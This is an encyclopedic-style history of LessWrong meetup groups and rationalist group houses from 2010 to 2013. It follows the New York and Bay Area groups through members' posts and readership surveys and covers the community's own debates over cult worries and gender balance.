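# LessWrong meetup groups and rationalist group houses, 2010 to 2013

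## Who read LessWrong in 2010, and why did they want to meet?

LessWrong is a community website about clear thinking that the American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Between 2010 and 2013, its readers began to hold weekly gatherings, which they called meetups, in New York, the San Francisco Bay Area and other cities. Some attendees moved in together, in homes for several unrelated adults that they called group houses. Members call themselves rationalists, meaning people who work at reasoning well, a sense unrelated to the philosophical rationalism of Descartes. Most of the evidence about the groups is members' own writing from the time, and the writers had to consider their friends and, in a few cases, their employers.

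### The website and its connection to AI

LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. Its main writers were Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. *A brief history of LessWrong* (Bloom, 2019) describes the blog's general theme as how people can form more accurate beliefs despite biases such as wishful thinking and overconfidence. Yudkowsky wrote for it almost daily, and readers came to call his long series of essays on reasoning the Sequences. In February 2009 he used those essays to start LessWrong as a separate site, with voting on comments. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, people other than the administrators could publish posts from March 5.

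LessWrong was a site about wishful thinking, but it also had a position on artificial intelligence, which came from Yudkowsky's other work. In 2000 he had founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that set out to create "friendly AI", its name for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. (In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.) *History of Less Wrong*, a page on the site's wiki, describes how that work led to LessWrong. Around 2001 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people interested in radical future technology, and he often complained that the people he argued with there could not think in ways he found obvious. He tried to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. That failed, and he withdrew to work on AI safety himself. When that went more slowly than he wanted, he returned to teaching,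 hoping to build a culture that would keep producing people able to do the research.

In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, a March 2009 post, Yudkowsky called it a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site that many causes benefit when people reason better, because it takes a little more rationality than usual to see the case for them. He gave atheism and marijuana legalization as examples and described his own institute as the extreme one. After years of getting nowhere, he had turned to "creating rationalists". He accepted that not all of the people he trained would take an interest in his own project.

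He made the same connection publicly that year in "Cognitive Biases and Giant Risks", a talk at the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit. One of his examples was the conjunction fallacy, in which people find a story more believable as it gains details, although each added detail makes it less probable. A reporter for The New Atlantis (2009) thought the example ridiculous, on the grounds that "plausible" and "probable" mean different things. In a comment on the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, which invited volunteers to work with the institute, one reader of the site described slowly waking up to the fact that people there treated existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity's permanent ruin, as "a Real Problem".

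### The 2009 case for meeting in person

Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in March and April 2009 with a series of posts about groups. In his summary of them, *The Craft and the Community*, he described the series as a list of action items and warnings for anyone who might later build a community around reasoning. He argued, roughly, that the kind of people who read LessWrong are bad at joint projects because of habits that rationality itself doesn't require. He thought it would help them most to meet regularly in person around work that needed doing.

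In *Why Our Kind Can't Cooperate*, Yudkowsky recalled writing an annual fundraising appeal for a nonprofit he did not name, presumably the Singularity Institute, and sending it to several mailing lists full of programmers, atheists and science fiction fans. People immediately began posting their reasons for not giving. Some questioned the mission, and others suggested richer donors but did not offer to approach them. Meanwhile, donations were arriving through PayPal, some with warm private notes, but none of the donors told the lists. Each donor therefore had reason to feel alone, and on returning the next day saw only arguments against giving. Yudkowsky compared this with his childhood synagogue, where members called out their pledges from their seats and raised any objections at another time.

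Yudkowsky blamed his readers' difficulty working as a group on two habits. They were quick to voice disagreement but embarrassed to voice agreement, and they thought strong feeling unbecoming in a rational person. Members of a mailing list underestimate how much they agree when nobody bothers to say so, just as members of a cult overestimate it when nobody dares to dissent. Teaching people only to find flaws in arguments can therefore make them less capable as a group. Yudkowsky wanted lessons in agreeing as well as disagreeing, and even imagined trainees in uniform applauding a speaker, though he conceded that his audience would hear this as an open admission of being a cult. In a companion post he added that such people ask too much of a group before they will join it, as if fifty of them were dividing a sum of money and each held out for 20 percent.

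About a week later, in *Can Humanism Match Religion's Output?*, Yudkowsky asked why the Catholic Church can mobilize people for a simple charitable project so much better than any atheist could. He suspected that having neighbors in the same building every week who shared the cause mattered more than the obvious answer, fear of hell. He thought the largest step open to rationalists was probably to hold "regular physical meetings of people contributing to the same task", mainly for motivation and secondarily for coordination. He bet that his readers would get a lot more done if they all lived within five miles of one another, but they were thinly spread over the world, and he doubted that video calls would be a substitute.

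The next day, in *Church vs. Taskforce*, Yudkowsky described what such a group might look like. Churches provide company and help almost by accident, he argued, because their official purpose is worship. A group meant to provide those things would share a building with other groups, do more matchmaking, and take special care of people who had just moved to town, since they most lack a community. He wanted the groups to form around useful work. A big city might support a group of 50 Linux programmers, while a smaller one might have to settle for a more loosely defined group of 15 programmers or, in the early days, "15 fellow rationalists" with various projects.

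The only evidence for this is one fundraiser, as its organizer remembered it, and an explanation of why Catholics give that Yudkowsky offered as a guess. He admitted that he probably did not understand church communities very well. He also had a stake in the answer, because he worked for an institute that needed donors and researchers, and organized readers were more likely than scattered ones to become either.

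Readers objected in the comments. Scott Alexander, a regular contributor who then wrote as Yvain, thought that Yudkowsky had left out the most important factor, commitment. He argued that churches and cults get results because their members have committed to an official body with a hierarchy, whereas LessWrong's readers would leave as soon as taking part became inconvenient. To match the Church, Yudkowsky would have to ask for oaths and a painful initiation, though Alexander thought that even a laminated five-dollar membership card might help. Another commenter advised people to do something worthwhile together and let the bonding follow, because groups that meet for the sake of togetherness tend to become absorbed in themselves. A third raised an objection that was awkward for a community based on skill at reasoning. This commenter belonged to several arts and nightlife communities, and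 said that acceptance held them together and that none of them would have worked if they had admitted only the cleverest 5 percent.

Some of Yudkowsky's own warnings were about how people in close contact treat each other. He cautioned readers against "other-optimizing", or pressing a friend to use the one method in twenty that happened to work for you, and he thought it exceptionally dangerous when the person doing it had power over the other. He also borrowed a point from an essay on martial arts schools, that students who cannot test a skill in the real world end up trusting the teacher. By late April he thought the series had pushed people somewhat in the wrong direction, toward conversation about conversation.

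Readers still wanted to meet, and those in New York first gathered in April 2009. The first commenter under *Church vs. Taskforce* proposed that any LessWrong meetups should include book clubs. Readers were still drawing the comparison with churches in January 2011, when *Should we have secular churches?* cited a study that attributed the greater happiness religious people report to their church's social network rather than their beliefs. One commenter replied that their own rationalist community already offered the social benefits of a church.

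### The audience

No one surveyed LessWrong's readers in 2010. The nearest surveys were in 2009, with 166 respondents, and in late 2011, with 1,090. Alexander wrote up the 2011 answers in *2011 Survey Results* and ran the survey again in 2012 and 2013. The 2012 answers are a good deal of help in describing the readership of 2010, because half of the respondents who gave a figure had been on the site for two years or more.

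| | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 1,090 | 1,195 | 1,636 |
| Days open | 33 | 23 | 40 |
| Male | 89% | 89.2% | 88.8% |
| Female | 8.4% | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| Mean age | 27.2 | 27.8 | 27.4 |
| In the United States | not reported | 54.9% | 54.7% |
| Had been to a meetup | 231 (23.4%) | 320 (27%) | 466 (28.5%) |
| Had never been to one | not reported | 834 (70.5%) | 1,134 (69.3%) |

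Most readers were young men. Of the 2011 respondents, 43% were students, about a third were computer scientists, and about 86% were white. The share of women was low but had tripled since 2009. In 2011, 28% had been reading since the days of Overcoming Bias, and 18% had come through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction that Yudkowsky began publishing online in February 2010.

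They were less worried about AI than he was. In 2012 Alexander asked which disaster was most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI came third with 13.5%, behind an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse. At least three-quarters of those who reported their donations had given nothing to the Singularity Institute or to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit founded that year to teach reasoning skills in workshops. Most of these people probably did not come to meetups because of the institute's mission.

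Loneliness is a likelier motive, though the evidence for it is indirect. In 2012, 53% of respondents were single. About 59% came from families with at least a lukewarm belief in God, but only 5% were theists themselves, so a fair number must have grown up with a congregation and then left it. Yudkowsky's comparison with churches would have had some force for them. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, a much later magazine article, gives a harsher account, in which the promise of the Sequences appeals most to people with serious problems they desperately need to solve. The article is about groups that went badly wrong, so it is better evidence about them than about the ordinary reader of 2010.

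The 320 respondents to the 2012 survey who had been to a meetup could include people who went once in 2010 and never returned, as well as weekly regulars. The number is also too low as a count of everyone who had ever gone. Alexander said he knew people whose lives more or less revolved around the community and who had not taken the survey, including a friend who mostly just went to meetups and had not seen it. As a share of the whole readership, 27% is probably too high, because casual readers are less likely than committed ones to fill in a long questionnaire. The survey also missed many active users. Another member had counted 1,390 accounts with at least ten comments, while only about 600 of the 2012 respondents had ever commented.

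Of the 1,636 people who answered Alexander's 2013 survey, 159 (9.7%) went to meetups regularly and 307 (18.8%) had been once or a few times. When asked about in-person contact, 1,316 said they did not interact with the community that way. That is more than the number who had never been to a meetup, so at least 146 of them had tried one. Another 94 people (5.7%) said they saw other members "all the time".

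## How did the New York group become a circle of friends?

New York's readers first gathered on April 24, 2009. Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's fellow writer on Overcoming Bias, was in the city for a conference on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, and organized an evening for readers. About 15 people came. One of them, Will Ryan, gave everyone his business card and asked them to email him so he could set up a mailing list. They called themselves Overcoming Bias NYC. The group is the oldest of the community's local chapters, according to mingyuan, Ravid and Multicore in *Meetups & Local Communities*, an index page on LessWrong.

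Nearly all the evidence about the next two years comes from Ryan, who ran the group from April 2010 and wrote on LessWrong as Cosmos. In March 2011 he published a long post there, *Less Wrong NYC: Case Study of a Successful Rationalist Chapter*. LessWrong Wiki's *NYC meetup group* (2018) mostly repeats Ryan's sentences with "I" changed to his name, so it isn't independent evidence. Ryan was writing as an advocate. He wanted readers elsewhere to start groups or move to New York, and he thought that people able to teach the group's methods should be able to make money from it. He was also very happy, and wrote that before the group took off he had not believed life could be so much fun.

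### A fixed time and place

Jasen Murray was the keenest to keep the gatherings going, and he organized them for the first year. At first the group improvised its times and places. Then in August 2009 Murray promised to be at a set place and time twice a month and to stay for at least two hours, whether or not anyone else came.

Ryan thought this worked because enough people liked Murray and wanted to see him anyway. Several began to come every time, and the group had a regular meetup. In most small groups, nobody wants to cross a city to sit alone in a diner, so everyone waits to hear who else is going. Murray's promise probably solved this problem too, because anyone who came would have at least his company for two hours.

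Ryan also found that asking all the members when they were free rarely produced a date that suited everyone and could lead to long indecision. He advised organizers to announce a time, a place and a topic, and let people complain. Those who wanted to come but couldn't would explain why, and after a few rounds the organizer would find a plan that suited most of them. This seems a good method for people who are quicker to object than to agree, a tendency Yudkowsky had complained about in 2009.

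Scott Alexander had wanted oaths, or at least membership cards, to hold readers like these together. In New York only one person made a commitment, and that seems to have been enough to keep the group together for the next eight months.

### Weekly meetings, and a ban on talk of AI

Murray left in April 2010 to run the Singularity Institute's Visiting Fellows program, and Ryan took over. The group immediately agreed to meet every week, with a game night every other week. It also moved most of its meetups from a public diner to a private home, where members no longer had to talk over loud crowds or order food. Discussions turned from general theory to specific problems. In June Ryan and the others began to hold "strategy sessions", in which the group helped a member, at that member's request, think through how to improve their life.

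The group also adopted what Ryan called "a temporary taboo" on discussing friendly AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. The LessWrong Wiki gives a slightly milder rule, against extended discussion. Ryan did not explain the taboo or say when it ended, but he listed it among the changes that turned the meetups into "a social group that focused on practical life benefits". The most likely reason is that arguments about AI went on for a long time and gave people nothing they could use right away. They may also have put off newcomers, some of whom told Ryan that they found discussions on LessWrong intimidating and did not feel qualified to join in.

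The New York group had its best year after making worry about AI a taboo subject, which fits poorly with the idea that this worry drove the meetups. The group stayed in contact with the Singularity Institute, though. Murray and Michael Vassar, then the institute's president, came back to visit, and Ryan thought the contact had helped both sides. By March 2018 the group's weekly topics included "Safely Interruptible Agents", a paper on building AI systems that people can safely stop.

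In October 2010 Ryan told everyone on the mailing list to reply or be removed. He wanted to know how many people he had and to energize the core members. He was asking about as much of them as Alexander would have with his laminated card, and he did so only after the group had something people would mind losing.

According to Ryan, the group's acceleration began that month. More women began to attend the group, which had been almost entirely male. Divia, a rationalist from the West Coast, came for a long stay and brought new ideas. People reported that they were happier, and they began asking one another for practical advice on the mailing list. Several members ended relationships, and some started new ones within the group. Ryan did not claim that the roll call caused all this, and so much happened at once that it is impossible to tell from his account how much it contributed.

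### What Ryan thought made it work

Ryan's "true secret" was that the members had become friends who would have spent time together anyway. They went camping, sang karaoke badly on purpose, got lost in the woods and jumped off waterfalls. Ryan started hugging people in June 2010, and others took it up. By the time he wrote his post, members greeted one another with hugs instead of handshakes. He believed this had a profound psychological effect.

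He wrote that almost all of the group's growth came from members bringing their friends, and very little from LessWrong's growing readership. People came back because they liked the company. By early 2011 the New Yorkers were more than local LessWrong readers, so surveys of the site's readership are a poor guide to them.

Some newcomers had to be taught material that longtime members had already read. Ryan posted a public notice on Meetup.com, *Truth, Bayes and Rationality*, inviting anyone interested to a classroom on the Bowery on Saturday, February 5, 2011. Andrew Rettek, a member, was to present the first part of the Sequences, on what counts as evidence and why anyone should care about truth. Afterwards they planned to eat and keep talking at some seats near a Whole Foods.

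Ryan thought most useful conversations happened among two or three people, or four at most. Members broadly agreed that discussions with the whole group were fun but rarely changed anyone's mind. When a few of them shared an interest, they could practice it together, find out quickly what worked and then teach the rest. This may be why he cared so much about members seeing each other between meetups, since the weekly gathering of the whole group was too large for the conversations he valued most.

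When Ryan wrote, the group had recently started setting weekly goals. Each member chose either the step that would most change their life or one that pushed them well outside their comfort zone, and reported on it the following week. Ryan thought that most people never set explicit goals, and that it is hard to admit to friends that you have done nothing. Members would presumably have felt less pressure to follow through in a group of strangers.

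He was most enthusiastic about what he called epistemic privilege, meaning membership in a group of people whose reasoning you trust. Each member could study something different and pass on the results, and the rest could adopt them without repeating the work. The group had picked up ideas about metabolism, exercise, meditation, hypnosis and several kinds of therapy this way. He also told members that if everyone else in the group agreed and they didn't, they should treat that as strong evidence.

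These two pieces of advice do not fit together well. If members take their views on diet from the one person who has studied it, a dozen of them agreeing is hardly better evidence than that person's opinion alone, and mistakes spread as easily as discoveries. A few weeks later, a LessWrong commenter also warned that because people gain standing when others follow their advice, even an honest adviser with a good record may offer pleasant rationalizations, particularly about careers, love and money.

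The case study is one enthusiastic organizer's report on his own friends. Ryan did not compare the group with one that had done things differently, and he gave no figures for happiness, attendance or goals met. He could describe only the people who had stayed. Another member said in the comments that some people came once or a few times and then stopped, seldom explaining why. Some had probably moved and some didn't like what the group did, but the member had no good data.

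It is also hard to know how much of the benefit had to do with rationality. A lonely person who finds dozens of friends will usually be happier, whatever they have in common. One defender of the group thought this objection relied on hindsight, because many things might make a given person happier, most of them don't work, and nobody would have told a particular unhappy New Yorker a year earlier to go and meet some rationalists. On this view, people had used reasoning to find the group. That is a fair point about those who had tried several things and chosen the group deliberately, but it applies less well to those who came because a friend invited them, and by Ryan's account that was nearly everyone who joined later.

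Readers still took up the advice. One who had just started a group in Sydney called the post exactly what was needed, and others wrote from Helsinki, Ohio and the Bay Area that they would try it. Alignment Forum's *Less Wrong Meetup Group Resources*, the community's page of tips for organizers, took most of its material from the post.

### Yudkowsky's letter

Yudkowsky visited the group early in 2011 and wrote to its members afterwards. In April, at Tom McCabe's suggestion, he posted the letter on LessWrong as *Epistle to the New York Less Wrongians* (Yudkowsky, 2011). He called them the first readers of the site to form a real community, and the forerunner of what he hoped would be a worldwide one.

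In 2009 Yudkowsky had wanted groups to form around useful work, but the New York group had begun by spending time together. He admitted that he had not understood how much it mattered for members to enjoy themselves until he saw them doing it, and he did not think they could or should separate the fun from the rationality. Vassar had feared that the group was losing sight of both reasoning and improving the world, and that newcomers might wonder what rationality offered them that a paleo diet did not. Yudkowsky was less worried once he had met the members, observing that most groups so keen on odd new ways of living would have been reading each other's auras by then.

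He wanted the New Yorkers to figure out how to teach hard work and courage, two things he thought the Sequences had neglected. As a small example of courage, he described leaving New York with two partly used MetroCards, noticing that he was reluctant to offer them to strangers, and making himself ask three times before somebody took them. He also wanted members to record the results of whatever they tried, because he thought they would otherwise end up like psychoanalysts, trying things that sounded like good ideas. He added that it would be wonderful if some of them founded companies that made millions or billions of dollars.

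The letter is often cheerful, but in it Yudkowsky warned that if the group became too large and not reasonable enough, and forgot its larger purposes, "the first major speedbump you hit would splinter the group". He did not say that New York already met these conditions. He was sure that there would be a speedbump, but did not know what it would be.

Much of his advice was about whom to let in and whom to send away. He suggested trying especially hard to recruit people who get things done, above all those who could organize, because he expected the supply of organizers to limit the group's growth. He thought members should praise one another for what they had accomplished, and only sparingly for self-improvement. On the West Coast, he said, he kept hearing about somebody's amazing progress in fixing themselves, then heard the same a month later, but never heard of anything the person had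 done.

He proposed that the group help a member who dragged the others down for a fixed period, perhaps four months, and then dismiss them. A committee of three might decide, so that no single person could take pity and say "Yes, you can stay." He said anyone who frightened off newcomers, including men who behaved creepily toward women, should get an ultimatum or be dismissed at once. He pointed out that people no longer live in tribes of 80, where sending one person away is a huge and permanent decision.

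The group's own practice was much gentler. The member who had no data on dropouts said it had turned away one person in its history, who had been drinking too much and disrupting meetings for several weeks. After discussing it for several hours, the others said the person could keep coming if sober, but the person chose not to return.

Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky was too strict or too lenient. One thought a bare threshold of competence was too low, because a group averaging nine out of ten for rationality might achieve several times as much per person as one averaging eight. Another replied that people find it hard to tell incompetence from personal dislike, and that it was safer to deal with specific problems, such as a man who scares women away, than to keep trying to improve the membership. A third reminded organizers that an excluded person's friends may leave in protest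 if the decision looks capricious. This was a serious risk in a group that had grown almost entirely through friendships.

One commenter questioned the whole project, treating the New York group as pleasant but beside the point. The commenter wrote that the Singularity Institute had about four real researchers, none of whom was really working on friendly AI, and that it was too early to put a lot of effort into building communities only slightly more rational than others.

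### Was it a cult?

A reader commenting on Ryan's case study quoted his sentence about members leaving old relationships and starting new ones within the group, and added "Cult alert." Another asked whether people should worry if a partner was considering going to a LessWrong meetup.

Yudkowsky replied that the group had shown that rationality makes people more attractive. He imagined someone whose partner, when hurt, accuses them of being cruel. This person joins a group and meets single people who, when hurt, apologize for their reaction and admit that their feelings have not caught up with what they know. The group's members also understand the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of sticking with something because one has already invested in it. Yudkowsky thought the outcome was obvious, and he said that women in the group were discovering the same thing about men. He added that he was tired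 of hearing the word "cult" whenever rationalists tried to cooperate as well as a model railroad club.

Others were not persuaded. One pointed out that if you bring together people who share anything, even bad breath, some of them will pair off, and this does not make bad breath attractive. The same commenter thought that members who could no longer stand anyone else's company had badly handicapped themselves and made the accusation more justified. Another reader found Yudkowsky's model apology a bit of a turnoff and preferred the plainer version he had ranked below it.

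A commenter who had seen cult psychology firsthand said nothing like it was happening in New York. The commenter expected a group of good reasoners to have more breakups than usual, because they would be less likely to stay in an unhappy relationship out of a misplaced sense of duty. Someone else suggested that "cult alert" might just be advice to watch how the group looked to outsiders.

The remark about bad breath seems to answer Yudkowsky's argument about the new relationships, but it does not explain why people ended the old ones. Nobody in the discussion gave numbers, and "several" breakups among dozens of people, most of them probably in their twenties, could be ordinary.

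Asterisk's later article on rationalist groups that went badly wrong describes six-hour sessions in which a trainer broke members down psychologically. Most of the members were ill, traumatized, out of work or barely able to pay for a place to sleep. Ryan's New Yorkers, by contrast, chose which meetups to attend, and people who lost interest stopped coming. That counts in the group's favor, but Ryan was celebrating a group he organized, so his account would be unlikely to mention signs of trouble.

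The *Epistle* raised the subject of cults again, partly because of its title. Two readers approvingly compared it with Paul's letters, and another began planning a rationalist Bible. One commenter wrote a mock history of the cult's end in 2024, in which a "Bayes Tribunal" expels members for being insufficiently awesome until the last 150 freeze themselves. Some readers found the mock history distracting or badly written, but one voted for it because it showed what outsiders might find plausible. Another asked whether Yudkowsky's committee would lead to "evaporative cooling", in which a group's moderate members leave and those who remain grow more extreme.

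### Women in the group

Ryan advised organizers to deal with the shortage of women as early as possible, because a balanced group attracts more people of both sexes. He told them to look hard for women who might be interested, and to take care when discussing contentious questions about gender in front of newcomers. The post originally linked this advice to an article with "PUA" (pickup artist, a man who studies techniques for seducing women) in its title.

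A commenter objected that this reduced the problem to women disliking frank talk about social life, when in fact they disliked pickup artists. The commenter suggested that rationalists might do better if they stopped portraying women as silly, manipulative and irrational. Someone replied that the article had not been about seduction, and the link was removed from the post. Others defended pickup advice as a useful account of how people behave, no worse than sales or marketing. One woman said she had never noticed the site alienating women, but added that she might not be very observant.

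The most practical answer came from a woman in the New York group, who wrote that members should invite women they know who seem likely to enjoy it, as a friend had invited her. She didn't think anyone needed to "paint it pink". The rest of the group's growth had also come through personal invitations, which have the advantage that newcomers arrive already knowing somebody.

In the comments on the *Epistle*, one reader reported that men at meetups elsewhere swarmed around each woman present. One man said he routinely joined in, while others had not seen it at their meetups. Another man said he would prefer a men-only club because he thought sexual impulses interfered with sound judgment. A woman who wrote as Alicorn mocked the idea and said she disliked people announcing groups that would exclude her because of her sex. When someone suggested that a support group for rape victims might reasonably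 exclude men, she agreed to reconsider her general rule. Several commenters thought the man deserved a serious answer because he had stated his preference politely, while others thought he had not considered what everyone else would lose under his plan.

A New York member replied that, in their experience, both men and women were more likely to come when the gender ratio was less lopsided, and that the group talked about things like clustering algorithms and prediction markets, which nobody needed to leave the room for. The LessWrong Wiki says that the group was "starting to normalize its gender ratio", but neither it nor Ryan gives a figure.

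### Three groups, and plans for more

By March 2011 the group was outgrowing its usual meeting place, and Ryan thought it was reaching a size at which coordination breaks down. The members decided to split into three weekly groups. Rettek's, at Columbia University, would teach newcomers about cognitive biases. Ryan's would work on self-development through goals and shared skills. Zvi Mowshowitz, another member, would keep up the original discussions and game nights and try new formats. Anyone could attend any group, and the organizers would add more if these filled up. Ryan also hoped that many members would eventually live together, as some later did in a house called Highgarden.

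Yudkowsky had been unsure about splitting. He thought the members should discuss the problem thoroughly before anyone proposed a solution, and he doubted that a separate group would keep to its purpose without a capable organizer who was also a good reasoner. Three people in New York were willing to try.

The arrangement may not have lasted, since on July 1, 2012, Tom McCabe mentioned only one regular weekly meetup in *New York Less Wrong*, on Tuesday evenings with Mowshowitz as the contact. McCabe, who had recently moved to the city, wanted more events like the large summer solstice gathering the group had just held, where members met many people who didn't normally come to meetups. He planned to host meetups on Saturday afternoons for those who were busy during the week, and the group would hold a bigger party about once a month. The events planned for July were a pool party in New Jersey,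 a camping trip led by Raymond Arnold, who had started the group's winter solstice ritual, and an evening of dancing after a game of Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go.

McCabe wanted the group to grow past Dunbar's number, the supposed limit of about 150 relationships that one person can maintain. He thought the Bay Area had already reached that size. A large community might divide into close-knit circles, or it might become a "swamp" where people lost touch. He observed that five people who meet regularly get to know one another better, while regular conferences of 500 probably won't bring you closer to any of the people there. He also expected more fighting over status, because leading a thousand people is worth competing for, whereas the leader of a group of ten is usually whoever has the most comfortable apartment.

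He listed seven possible remedies, gave a drawback for each, and did not know which would work. A private wiki with members' faces and interests would help people find someone they had liked at a party, but somebody would have to maintain it. If many members held meetups at home, the events would be less crowded, but the best ones might lose good people to the others. He feared that formal membership with dues, which was close to what Alexander had wanted in 2009, would start quarrels about money and make it harder for interesting new people to join.

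A reader from outside New York asked why the New York group wanted to build a community. One commenter, who had been tempted to go to church for the company, answered that belonging to a community is pleasant in itself and that people keep up good habits more easily among others who share them. Someone else thought a group also needed a goal beyond its own existence, which had been Yudkowsky's view from the start. In November 2017, according to the LessWrong Wiki, the weekly meetups drew between 7 and 15 people, no more than had come to Hanson's evening in 2009.

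## How did meetups grow in the Bay Area and spread to other cities?

In Berkeley, the meetups outgrew that size in their second month. Lucas Sloan had heard that many LessWrong readers lived in or near the city, and he invited them to a Starbucks on Shattuck Avenue on the evening of September 5, 2010. According to the comments on his notice, *Berkeley LW Meetup Sunday September 5* (Sloan, 2010), 7 people came. They waited there for 45 minutes, then walked to a restaurant and talked about willpower, Gödel's theorem and whether the universe is computable.

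Readers had already met a few times elsewhere in the Bay Area. One attendee thought the first of those meetups, at a restaurant in Millbrae, had gone less well than later ones in people's homes, where guests had room to move between conversations. A meetup in Sunnyvale lasted more than eight hours because people started talking about friendly AI, which the New York group had made taboo.

About 20 people came to the Berkeley meetup in October 2010 and ate dinner under a Tyrannosaurus skeleton. *Berkeley LW Meetup Saturday November 6* (2010) announced the next one, at a Starbucks. After a reader complained that the Starbucks was tiny, Sloan, who had posted the announcement, moved the meetup to another one a block away on Oxford Street. That winter, readers commenting on *Berkeley LW Meet-up Saturday February 5* (2011) were arranging carpools from San Mateo and Mountain View, across the bay.

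By March 2011 about 40 people were coming to the meetups. In *Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community* (2011), Sloan wrote that this was beyond his wildest dreams, but that he found the meetups less satisfying than when 7 people came. He said he had been organizing for about eight months, though only six had passed since the first evening at the Starbucks.

### Too large and too rare

Sloan had just read Ryan's post about the New York group, and for two months he had been hearing from people who came back delighted from visits there. He wanted the same closeness in the Bay Area. He wrote that he was friendly with everyone who came to Berkeley but was not friends with all of them, including some he had seen many times.

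Sloan first blamed the size of the meetups. At the first one, all 7 people had joined one conversation. A crowd of 40 split into about ten groups of four, and people kept drifting between groups as their interest rose and fell. Guests at the earlier house meetups had liked that freedom, but Sloan thought it kept people from getting to know even a few of the others. He also thought a month was long enough to forget someone. When people did meet, they discussed high-minded topics and skipped the small talk that he believed friendships are built on.

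The arithmetic supports him. Seven people make 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2), while 40 people make 780 (40 × 39 ÷ 2). Someone who wanted to speak to each of the other 39 in a four-hour evening would have about six minutes for each. If the 40 instead sat at random in groups of four and stayed there, any two would have a 1 in 13 chance of sharing a group, so at monthly meetups they would talk about once every 13 months. If eight people met every week and split at random into two groups of four, any two would share a group roughly every other week. People don't choose their seats at random, but the difference is large enough that this hardly matters.

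Sloan was describing his own feelings, and as the organizer he was probably more aware than most of how many people he hadn't gotten to know. Attendance had kept growing, so plenty of others must have liked the large meetups enough to come back or bring someone.

### Two weekly meetups, then three

Sloan proposed holding more meetups, which he called a partial solution. From March 23 he would host one every Wednesday at the Starbucks in Berkeley. From March 24 Shannon Friedman and Divia Melwani, presumably the Divia who had stayed with the New York group, would host another every Thursday at Tortuga, a shared house in Mountain View. Friedman had already hosted a party-like meetup there in February, according to *South Bay Less Wrong Meetup Saturday Feb 26th* (2011). Sloan kept one large Saturday meetup a month for newcomers and guests, and set up a mailing list for the whole region.

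He expected the weekly meetups to be smaller because people would feel less pressure to come to any particular one. A commenter also worried that if the evenings had no topic, people could always tell themselves they would come next week and might stop coming at all. The community's page of tips for organizers, which a commenter under Sloan's post had suggested creating, later supported this concern. Unfocused social evenings usually drew few people, according to Alignment Forum, because members found it harder to justify going out just to spend time together.

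The first week also had some problems. One reader promised to attend both new meetups and asked others to vote his comment down if he missed them. He then missed them and asked for the downvotes. Somebody, perhaps the same person, wrote from the Starbucks that they couldn't find the group.

Both meetups lasted, however. *Berkeley LW Meet-up Saturday May 7* (2011), the notice for the monthly gathering, advertised a party at that week's Wednesday meetup and half an hour of studying the Sequences before the Thursday one. By then Jason Green-Lowe, who posted as Mass_Driver, had started a third weekly meetup, at a restaurant in San Francisco. His post *San Francisco Meetup every Tues 5/10, 7 pm* (2011) said he had moved it from Thursdays to Tuesdays so that people could go to all three, and one reader planned to. Green-Lowe told newcomers not to worry about feeling awkward, since meetups were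 so new that "nobody really knows the right way to run them yet".

In June 2011 the monthly meetup moved for one evening to a building on Shattuck Avenue where the Singularity Institute had rented the ground floor and an apartment, according to its organizer in *Berkeley Monthly Meetup June 11th 7:00 PM* (2011). By January 2012 it was back at the Starbucks on Oxford Street, according to *Monthly San Francisco Bay Area meetup* (2012). That May the Berkeley group advertised a *Big Berkeley Meetup* (2012) on a Wednesday and a "Small Berkeley Meetup" on the Wednesday three weeks later, so its organizers apparently still wanted both large and small meetups.

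The Berkeley meetup also no longer depended on Sloan. *Berkeley visit report* (2012), written by a couple who spent four days in the city, names Nisan, a doctoral student in mathematics, as the organizer. When the usual host was unavailable one Wednesday in October, people on the mailing list suggested meeting at the old Starbucks. *Different location for Berkeley meetup* (2012), the notice for that meeting, joked about decision theory by telling readers to come if their coming implied that others would come too. Jasen Murray had solved the same coordination problem in New York by promising to be there.

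### Instructions for starting a group

Early in 2011 a member of the Singularity Institute's staff told readers in other places that starting a meetup was easy. They needed to choose a time and a fairly quiet place, announce both on LessWrong about a week ahead, and bring a sign. If nobody came, they would have spent a few hours reading in a restaurant.

One reader asked whether anybody had needed to be told this. Others said they had, because they had suspected that running a meetup involved more, and it helped to learn that it didn't. Another reader thought that people wait for someone else to start a group until they feel they have permission to start one themselves.

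It also helped to know that other readers lived nearby. In the same discussion, somebody listed the site's visitors by city over the past year. London came first with 56,788, ahead of New York with 41,422. Seattle, with 19,475, had the most of any city without a meetup, and a student at the University of Washington began planning one. Seattle had regular meetups by June. A reader in Helsinki, which was eighth on the list, asked who else lived there, and within a few comments they had agreed to meet on a Saturday in March. One person thought trying to hold meetups outside the United States and Britain was probably futile, but someone replied that they had worked in Tel Aviv, Jerusalem and Athens.

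So many people posted meetups that the announcements cluttered the front page, and from May 2011 the site ran a single round-up every Friday. Frank Adamek compiled it in 2012. In one edition of *Weekly LW Meetups*, Adamek (2012) asked every group to contact Nickolai Leschov, who was collecting information about all the groups and hoped to offer materials and perhaps some coaching. Organizers also shared materials on their own mailing list.

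Leschov was working with Luke Muehlhauser, the Singularity Institute's executive director, who had also asked Kaj Sotala to write a longer guide. *How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup* (2012) introduced Sotala's 33-page booklet, which was based on conversations with more than a dozen organizers. Sotala had posted a first version in March, after a week and a half of work, as *[Draft] How to Run a Successful Less Wrong Meetup*. It described six roles that a group should try to fill, including a welcomer, a networker and a "visionary", and advised organizers to keep members by making the group social.

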